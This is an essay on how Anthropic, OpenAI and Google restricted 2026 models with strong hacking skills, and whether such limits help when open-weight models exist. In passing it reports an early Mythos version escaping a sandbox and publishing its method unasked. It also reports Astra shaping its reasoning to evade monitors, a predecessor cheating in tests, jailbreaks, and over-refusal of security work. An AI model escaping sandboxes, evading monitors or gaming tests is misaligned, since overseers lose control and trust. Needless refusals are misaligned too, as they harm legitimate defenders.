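Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defended the decision in *Claude Mythos* by comparing it with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about a technology it didn't yet understand, whereas Anthropic could point to a specific danger. He thought general access would have given attackers unknown flaws in "essentially all the software on Earth". That claim goes beyond what the published tests showed, though a model that finds such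 flaws in even a few widely used programs could do enormous damage. Other commentators suspected the decision was a publicity exercise.

Anthropic also had reason to worry about the model's own conduct. During a test, an earlier internal version escaped from a sandbox as instructed, then published details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. It did not gain access to its own weights or to Anthropic's internal systems.

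### A limit the framework did not require

A footnote in the system card says that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low for the dangers the policy covers. It expected the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. The card covers hacking in a separate chapter.

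Anthropic's strictest restriction on a model did not come from the scaling policy it is best known for. A commenter on the forum post *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think* disputed the inference that the policy had failed to control the release. The commenter suggested that the footnote could simply mean the danger was specific to hacking, not the general danger from scaling that the policy exists to manage.

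The commenter's reading fits the rest of the card, but it doesn't remove the worry. The Responsible Scaling Policy would have allowed Anthropic to put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. The company was more careful than its policy required, which is evidence against the view that it restricts models only when a rule forces it to. But customers and the public had no threshold to check the decision against, and no published test for when the restriction should end. Future management could reverse such a decision without breaking or revising the policy.

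### Astra

At OpenAI, by contrast, the framework led to the restriction. The company had treated its models as High risk for hacking since February 2026, and on 1 September it gave Astra its first Critical rating.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, a program that runs code from web pages, that were made public between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers.

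Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One took control of a computer through the browser, and the other gave an ordinary account full control of the machine.

These results strongly support the claim that Astra can attack hardened software, but they don't fully establish its Critical rating. A model can receive that rating by meeting either of two conditions. The first is the ability to attack "many" critical systems without human help, and the announcement describes only a few. The second is the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met.

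OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced the rating. The rating itself delayed the release by only two days. In the announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards were now sufficient, and it released the model on 3 September. Most of the delay came from the weaker finding in August that Critical ability was possible.

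The public version's safeguards aim to stop people from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or carrying out whole attacks on well-defended targets. In tests where people tried to get round its training, Astra answered 8.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the training still fails far too often to be relied on alone, so OpenAI adds classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards. If the classifiers caught 90% of the requests that Astra wrongly answered (a made-up figure), about 0.85% of forbidden requests would get through. In practice, the share would probably be higher, because a disguised request that gets past one layer may well get past the other.

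OpenAI's monitoring of Astra has also become less reliable as a safeguard. The company monitors the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and automatically stops behaviour that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra also seems less inclined to misbehave. In simulated hacking tests that tempted models to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards took the bait in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. With less reliable monitoring, OpenAI depends more on Astra behaving well.

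### Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted a smaller model before it restricted its best one. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of a lightweight model specially trained to find and repair flaws, and offered it only to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had not published its selection criteria or a date for general release. On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program, a wider scheme with more than 650 partners, built around a newer version of that model.

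In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced the company's new frontier model on 30 September and said it would be "rolling out soon". Some Fairwind partners and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails, while everyone else had to wait for another version. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* that this later version would refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks.

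Google said it limited the release because it could release such abilities safely only in phases. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that the company was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

Google says Argon can find, confirm and repair critical flaws without human help. The security company Wiz used it to find a serious flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide, which earlier frontier models had missed. Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had repaired the flaw, so outsiders can't check the claim. In another of Wiz's tests, Argon was better than Google's specialised cyber model at finding and confirming flaws in live web systems without seeing their code.

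Google DeepMind also publishes a comparison with rival models on three security tests. CWE-bench measures how well a model repairs flaws, and ExploitGym measures how well it exploits them.

| Test | Argon | OpenAI's Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| ExploitGym | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 83.4% | 85.4% | No score |

By these figures, Argon was about as capable as a model that OpenAI had rated Critical four weeks earlier. Benchmarks can't settle whether Argon would meet OpenAI's threshold, which depends on attacks against real, well-protected systems. Still, the similar scores make it hard to argue that Argon needed no special precautions. They also suggest that several companies developed the most dangerous abilities at nearly the same time, which limits how long any one company can keep those abilities from attackers by delaying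 release.

The general release came on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, under the heading "now available for everyone". However, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reported that consumers needed a paid subscription. It also reported that Google was adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind. Google has since released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 54.8% on ExploitGym.

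### How long the limits lasted

| Model | First limited | General release | Interval | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Never; Fable 5, a later model with classifiers, came out on 9 June | 63 days | Mythos Preview itself, still open only to selected organisations on 1 October |
| Astra | 7 August, when OpenAI tightened internal controls | 3 September | 27 days | Advanced hacking functions, at first for a small group of testers |
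| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days | The version without cyber guardrails |

The intervals got shorter, but they were used for different purposes. Glasswing partners had nine weeks with a powerful model before the public could use anything similar. OpenAI spent most of its 27 days on its own security and safeguards. Outside defenders got no comparable head start, because the first testers of Astra's advanced functions gained access around the time of the general release.

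Thirteen days is a short time to repair software. At the hypothetical rate of a tenth of the remaining flaws each week, Google's partners would have fixed about 18% of them before the general release, and Anthropic's about 61%. Google's delay makes more sense as a final test of its guardrails with friendly users. Once the public has the model, refusals and classifiers have to keep attackers from using its hacking abilities, and the case for release depends on how well these guardrails work.

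Anthropic's classifiers for Mythos Preview sorted requests into three groups. The first was uses that are almost never innocent, such as making a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself). The second was work with legitimate uses but a high potential for harm, such as writing exploits, and the third was common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for software flaws. Anthropic monitored all three groups and blocked none for Glasswing partners. For later models on general sale, it planned to block the first group completely and the second in many or most cases.

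The plan sets the boundary roughly where attackers' work begins to differ from defenders'. A programmer can still look for a flaw in the company's website, but may not be able to prove that it is dangerous. Fable 5 was the first such model Anthropic put on general sale.

### How verified access works

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives the clearest account of how a company vets defenders. An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team, and Google runs a background check on the applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. If Google accepts the organisation, only its internal cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing teams may use the model. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Each user must log in individually with phishing-resistant authentication. The organisation must track who uses the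 model and may not share or resell access.

Google also restricts partners to simulating attacks with authorisation, reverse-engineering software, and analysing malware, all for defence or academic research. Google can't tell from a single request whether the target has permitted a simulated attack, so it has to rely on the background check and the partner's records.

OpenAI offers Astra at several levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky, which can depend on the user's past behaviour, get a stricter version that refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. A small group of testers received the advanced hacking functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders, after vetting, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published capability scores for Astra come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so they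 overstate what the public can get from the model.

Anthropic relied more heavily on monitoring in Project Glasswing. Its classifiers flagged possible misuse but let the exchange continue, so that false alarms wouldn't interrupt defenders. This suits a small group of known organisations, which Anthropic can question or expel, but it would be reckless with anonymous customers, because an attacker could get a working exploit before anyone reviewed the flag.

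Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that everyone inside it is honest. If 650 organisations each gave 20 employees access, 13,000 people could use the model. Even if only one in 10,000 of them wanted to misuse it, there would be more than one such person on average. Criminals could also take over an honest employee's account. Login rules and activity records are therefore important, and become more so each time a programme expands.

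As in biology, the selection favours large institutions. Google gives priority to governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and power networks, and companies whose software many others use. This priority is sensible because fixing one flaw in such software can protect millions of people. Independent researchers also find serious flaws, but a freelancer has no internal security team for Google to approve. Google does let any of its cloud customers use CodeMender, its tool for repairing code, with publicly available models.

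### The cost to security work

An overly broad block on biology requests mainly delays research, but one on security requests can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a block stops attackers from exploiting 50 flaws a year but also stops defenders from fixing 200 others, and attackers find and exploit 60 of those 200 by other means. The block has then led to a net increase of ten exploited flaws, though developers who count only the malicious requests they stop would consider it a success.

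Security researchers complained about Fable 5 soon after its launch. Doocs, a website that collects AI news, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Developers on Reddit said it was essentially unusable for checking code for flaws or reproducing known ones.

The complaints are anecdotal, and the anonymous false-positive study recorded no blocks in computer security. The two kinds of evidence are compatible because the study used exam questions about what terms mean, while security researchers give the model real code, reports of attacks and instructions to reproduce them. The study shows that the block did not cover everything in computer security, but it provides little evidence about how the block affected the work professionals wanted to do.

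*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Mowshowitz, points out that people who disliked the limits could keep using Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before. But security workers lost ground to attackers if the attackers could get help as good as Fable's elsewhere.

OpenAI warned users that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended in the long run. They may slow or stop legitimate defensive work, long automated tasks, and even work with no obvious connection to security. When the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that other companies have built on Astra, the task simply stops, which could waste several hours of work.

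There is little evidence that these restrictions now block less legitimate security work. Anthropic's 85% reduction in fallbacks in August concerned biology. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, but that result covers many kinds of requests and excludes interruptions by the classifiers and monitors around the model. In its launch posts, OpenAI promises further adjustments but gives no false-positive rate for security work. Defenders would need that rate to decide whether to depend on one of these models, as would anyone judging whether the limits prevent more attacks than they allow.

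## Whether one developer's limits reduce risk when other models exist

Even a perfect classifier does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. This is the main objection to the third premise of the argument from catastrophe, that a restriction lowers the chance of the harm. If determined people switch models, the rule burdens only honest users. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 security newsletter from Risky Business, applied this objection to hacking. It interpreted a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can reserve powerful hacking abilities for benign users any longer, and it agreed.

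In the earlier inequality, p0 was the chance of catastrophe without the rule. Let s be the chance if one developer blocks a dangerous use completely while every other model stays available. The rule can then lower the risk by at most p0 − s. If another model helps attackers just as much, s equals p0 and the rule does not lower the risk. If the alternatives are weaker or harder to use, the rule still lowers it somewhat. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much weaker or harder to use the alternatives are and how many attackers would switch to them.

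### How far behind the alternatives are

A rival closed model can catch up within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) covered tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. But an attacker who switches to a closed rival still has to get past that company's refusals, classifiers and account reviews. Open-weight models are a harder problem because their users can remove the safeguards.

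Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lower figure better measures how long a restriction delays access to a capability, since anyone could use Kimi from that day on. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

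The gap in hacking is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. The best open-weight model was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's best models of March (157) and April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Mythos Preview scored 165 and the best closed models scored 171, though some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025.

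These figures depend on the choice of tests. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### What the time is worth

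If open-weight models catch up within months, restricting one company's model can only delay attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) defends Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview on the grounds that such a delay is useful. It reports that partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similarly capable model. That figure does not show how many of the vulnerabilities were repaired. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after the Mythos announcement.

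A delay of T years is worth roughly

T × h + R

where h is the harm per year that attackers would do with the capability, and R is the later harm that defenders prevent by using the delay to make repairs.

For hacking, R can be large. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each week, as in the earlier invented example, they would fix 83% of them in four months and 96% in seven. If each of the same 1,000 flaws would lead to $1 million in damage, a four-month delay would cut the eventual damage from $1 billion to about $170 million.

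But publishing security fixes can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, with an attack costing about $1,000 in computing power. Someone could lose files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious web page. So defenders who use a head start to publish thousands of fixes also have to get them to users faster than before, or some of the benefit goes to attackers.

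It is hard to say whether the delay prevented much harm in 2026. AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible damage. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

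Neither the quiet month nor the busy one shows whether one developer's limits reduce risk when other models exist. Defenders had already spent four months repairing software before the quiet month, which may partly explain why it was quiet. The October disclosures include flaws that defenders found and reported, so they don't measure how much attackers gained from open-weight models.

In biology, R is close to zero over a few months because no defense can be deployed as fast as a software update. Better screening of DNA orders or new early-warning systems usually take years. Most of the value must therefore come from T × h, the harm prevented during the delay. In an earlier invented example, a biology block averted 10 expected deaths a year and caused 5. Suppose an equally useful open-weight model appears after four months and every attacker switches to it. By then the block has averted about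 3.3 deaths and caused about 1.7. After that, it averts none but keeps causing deaths at the same rate unless the biologists switch too.

Developers' newest closed models are usually ahead of open-weight ones, so applying a limit to each new model can keep attackers several months behind the newest models indefinitely. The benefit depends on how much more dangerous the newest closed model is than the best open-weight one, and that difference may be much smaller than the total danger the closed model poses. Developers therefore also have a reason to loosen limits on older models once open-weight ones have caught up.

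It is less clear how soon that happens in biology than in hacking. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

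### How many attackers would switch

Contrary to the assumption behind the bought-time argument, many attackers probably don't move to an open-weight model as soon as a good enough one exists. Most people who misuse a model are neither skilled nor patient, and some will give up when the assistant they already use refuses.

Cost does little to discourage switching. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, but people can rent computing power or pay a hosting company to run it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated corporate attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models it tested. Safeguards on open-weight models are little obstacle either. Fasano and colleagues got past those of GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using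 simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution, but AISI similarly found that safeguards on the open-weight models it tested barely hindered it.

When other models exist, misusers blocked by one developer still have to find a suitable alternative and set it up, which deters casual misusers much more than serious ones. Suppose that 1,000 people want to do serious harm, and a block makes 900 of them give up while 100 switch to another model. The block has stopped 90% of the attackers, but if each person who switched was 50 times as likely to succeed as each person who gave up, it has averted only about 15% of the expected harm (900 ÷ 5,900).

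Friction is therefore a good argument for blocks aimed at novices and opportunistic criminals. It does little to justify Anthropic's broad biology limits, which the company introduced partly to guard against well-resourced teams. Such a team can run any open-weight model, so when Claude is blocked, the team loses only whatever extra ability Claude has over that model.

### What makers of open-weight models can do

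Developers of open-weight models could forbid dangerous uses in their licences. Chae and colleagues explain why such clauses are hard to enforce, even when the developer discovers a violation. A usage policy generally binds only people who have agreed to it, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, so a court may decide that copyright doesn't protect model weights. The standard definition of open source also forbids licences from restricting use in any field, so an open-source licence can't ban weapons work.

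Some developers write usage restrictions into their own licences, as Meta does for its Llama models, and Chae and colleagues recommend licences designed for open-weight models. Such licences would help against a company that openly sells a prohibited service, but they would hardly deter someone who is building a weapon and already risks a long prison sentence.

Training a model to refuse is also a weak protection once its weights are public, because users can often undo the training. Keeping the model from learning the dangerous skill is more durable. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

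| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase, so removing explicit attack material probably can't remove most of the ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model was built on K3's base and differs mainly in later training. Anything the base had already learned about hacking may have survived the cuts.

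The substitution objection applies to Moonshot too. An attacker who wants the best open model on this test can choose DeepSeek's. If no other open model does better, Moonshot's restraint lowered the best score available to attackers by 4.8 percentage points, from 90.5% to 85.7%, and would have lowered it by more if DeepSeek had made similar cuts. The collective-action argument about Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also applies to open-weight developers.

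Outside tests suggest that the released model is still a capable attacker. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, compared with two for Mythos 5. Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the networks had no active defenders. Still, Moonshot published Kimi's weights only about five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted users.

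Neither model completed the hardest network, though OpenAI's Astra had. AISI did not test the version of Kimi without the cuts, so nobody outside Moonshot can say whether the cuts are why Kimi didn't complete it.

Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface for twelve days before it published the weights. A gap like this lets outsiders test a model while its maker can still withhold the weights. Twelve days is short for such testing, since AISI's results appeared more than a month after the weights came out.

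### The case for open release

Many people want open-weight models so that they can run them privately, adapt them to their work, and know that the maker can't change or withdraw them. These people have no interest in anything a safety framework restricts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. In East Africa, farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants without a signal.

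Mozilla's broader argument is about power. If a few companies own all the capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Developers' restrictions make this worry more concrete. A biologist whose question Fable won't answer can appeal only to Anthropic, and a freelance security researcher can't pass a vetting process designed for institutions. Both could use an open-weight model instead.

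Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Ament and colleagues didn't need Z.ai's permission to study how an unrestricted model exploits security fixes. Researchers can also inspect a downloaded model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers, and Lambert thinks open models provide balance between the two.

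Honest users can also switch to other models, which weakens the claim that one company's restrictions burden only them. If switching were effortless for everyone, a block would achieve nothing, but it would also barely burden honest users. In practice, switching is often easier for attackers, because a hospital or bank may have rules about which suppliers it can use, while a criminal can download whatever works best.

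The main argument against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models is that a developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability. It can loosen a restriction that proves too broad, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier within two months. This is a reason to test for catastrophic abilities before publishing weights, and to withhold the few models that have them. It is not a reason to withhold models without such abilities, such as one that diagnoses cassava disease. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

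## The charge that danger warnings are marketing

OpenAI had a model nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, so withholding Mythos kept such abilities scarce only briefly. Critics suspect that Anthropic also gained a reputation for having built an AI model too powerful to sell, and that this benefit lasted longer.

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, and journalists repeat the message for free. Outsiders can't use the model to check the claim. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) calls this kind of warning "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is a frightening story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, told without the prompts and interventions of the people involved.

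The charge doesn't require anyone to lie, because a company can mislead by publishing only its most dramatic results, even if they are true and its staff believe them. People who agree on little else share this suspicion. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, many of the AI industry's most vocal critics would agree with David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, that Anthropic's warnings are self-serving because they make AI companies seem more valuable.

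### GPT-2 and the 2019 precedent

Critics trace this marketing tactic to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The feared uses, which included fake news, impersonation and spam, were much less severe than the mass deaths considered in today's safety frameworks.

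OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. The company called its release decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, a phrase that spread through headlines such as the World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (2019). KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) credited the company with publishing hundreds of unselected samples and saying how many attempts each showcased sample had taken.

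In May 2019 OpenAI released a medium-sized version and shared the larger ones with selected partners. A follow-up report found no malicious use of the published versions, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also replicated it. OpenAI published the full model that November.

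This history counts against the warning about GPT-2, since little of the feared harm appeared and the delay stopped few people who seriously wanted the model from getting it. It is weaker evidence that the warning was a publicity trick. OpenAI said it wanted time for a discussion of publication norms, looked for misuse, and ended the delay after finding little. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision at the time, arguing that AI research needs a habit of considering misuse before release, which holds even if GPT-2 was harmless.

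Critics also note that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all signed the GPT-2 announcement before co-founding Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses them of using the same strategy for seven years: "scare, hype (evoking media interest), and (eventually) release".

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *Project Glasswing*, said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Within days, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in The Observer that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that weren't real. She later called the announcement "a marketing post" in The Guardian. The AI Now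 Institute also quotes her as saying that the danger let Anthropic present its refusal to allow even a limited release for independent evaluation as a public service.

Her point about existing tools matters for uplift because, if ordinary scanners find the same flaws, attackers already have most of the capability Anthropic was withholding.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026) complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". They cited research on similar models that catch nearly every real flaw but also report plausible ones in already repaired code. Even so, they considered the decision to withhold the model "evidence of seriousness". Schneier was harsher in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, saying that many smaller models were just as capable.

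In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played".

The sandboxing objection holds for the Firefox benchmark. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, also describes a browser attack in which the model combined four flaws and escaped two layers of sandbox. Outsiders could not check this at the time.

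The objection about open-weight models has some support. Schneier reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. But Marcus himself adds that those models worked on "a simplified preparation" of the task, and a flaw is much easier to spot in a short piece of code than in a whole operating system.

Whether the gain was incremental depends on the measure. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport considered a rise of about 16 percentage points on a benchmark of known flaws to be solid but unexceptional progress. In Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview succeeded in building working Firefox exploits 181 times, and the previous model succeeded twice. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the ability to build exploits as a main reason for the limited release, in *Measuring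 LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026).

Marcus returned to the subject in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, and mocked the idea that Mythos had stopped being dangerous in two months. This is unfair, because Anthropic had said in April that it eventually aimed to offer models of this class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Marcus's doubts about the safeguards are better supported. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified but reports that someone apparently jailbroke the public model soon after its release.

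OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the critics. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic did plan to charge its partners eventually, but it first offered them up to $100 million of free use. The same charge could be made against OpenAI, which by then had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and was also keeping it from the general public.

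### What outsiders could check

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of its evidence, since over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes, which are short codes computed from documents describing the withheld flaws. When Anthropic later publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April, but the hash can't show that the flaw was serious or typical.

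Anthropic also published some of the figures critics wanted. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced one critical flaw and several dozen lesser findings. Human experts checked 198 of the model's reports, agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and were within one level of it in 98%, so few of those reports can have been complete false alarms. But the model had already reviewed its own reports, and Anthropic sent the experts only the bugs it considered most severe. Khlaaf and Schneier were asking about the unfiltered output, which determines how much expert help an attacker or defender needs to use the model.

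The headline figure of "thousands" of zero-days had weaker support. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days. The figure came from Anthropic's launch posts, which extrapolated it from the small share of reports that people had reviewed.

The best independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, OODA Loop's repost of the institute's findings, calls the model "a step up" when abilities were already improving rapidly. This answers the suspicion that Anthropic had made up the ability, and partly answers Khlaaf's complaint about independent evaluation. It also supports Marcus's view that other models were not far behind.

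Software maintainers had mixed results with the model. In April, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 bugs in Firefox. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, signed a contract for access, waited weeks, and eventually got someone else to run the scan. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), his account of the result, reports that the scan found one vulnerability.

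In a passage quoted by bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. His test makes the comparison Khlaaf asked for, but it covers only one program, which other tools had already searched. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he describes the findings of Anthropic's later OSS-Scanner as trivial.

The evidence shows that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws. It is much less clear that the model was far ahead of everything else, and nobody has tested the claim that a general release in April would have led to disaster. Much of the press coverage treated these three claims as one, which suited Anthropic.

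### Scarce computing power

Some observers thought Anthropic lacked the computers to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. On launch day, BEP Research argued that the constraint was "not primarily about safety" and that the pricing page was the most important document Anthropic had published. After their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

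OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said something similar in an April memo to staff. She wrote that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not acquiring enough computing power, and that its story was built on "fear, restriction" and control by elites. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, reported the memo along with a new deal for Anthropic to use data centres run by CoreWeave.

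Later prices are consistent with an easing shortage of computing capacity. *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens* reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 launched in June at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable subscribers might need to buy usage credits after 23 June, as one would expect if Anthropic were still rationing capacity. But the lower price could also mean the new models were cheaper to run, or Anthropic wanted more customers.

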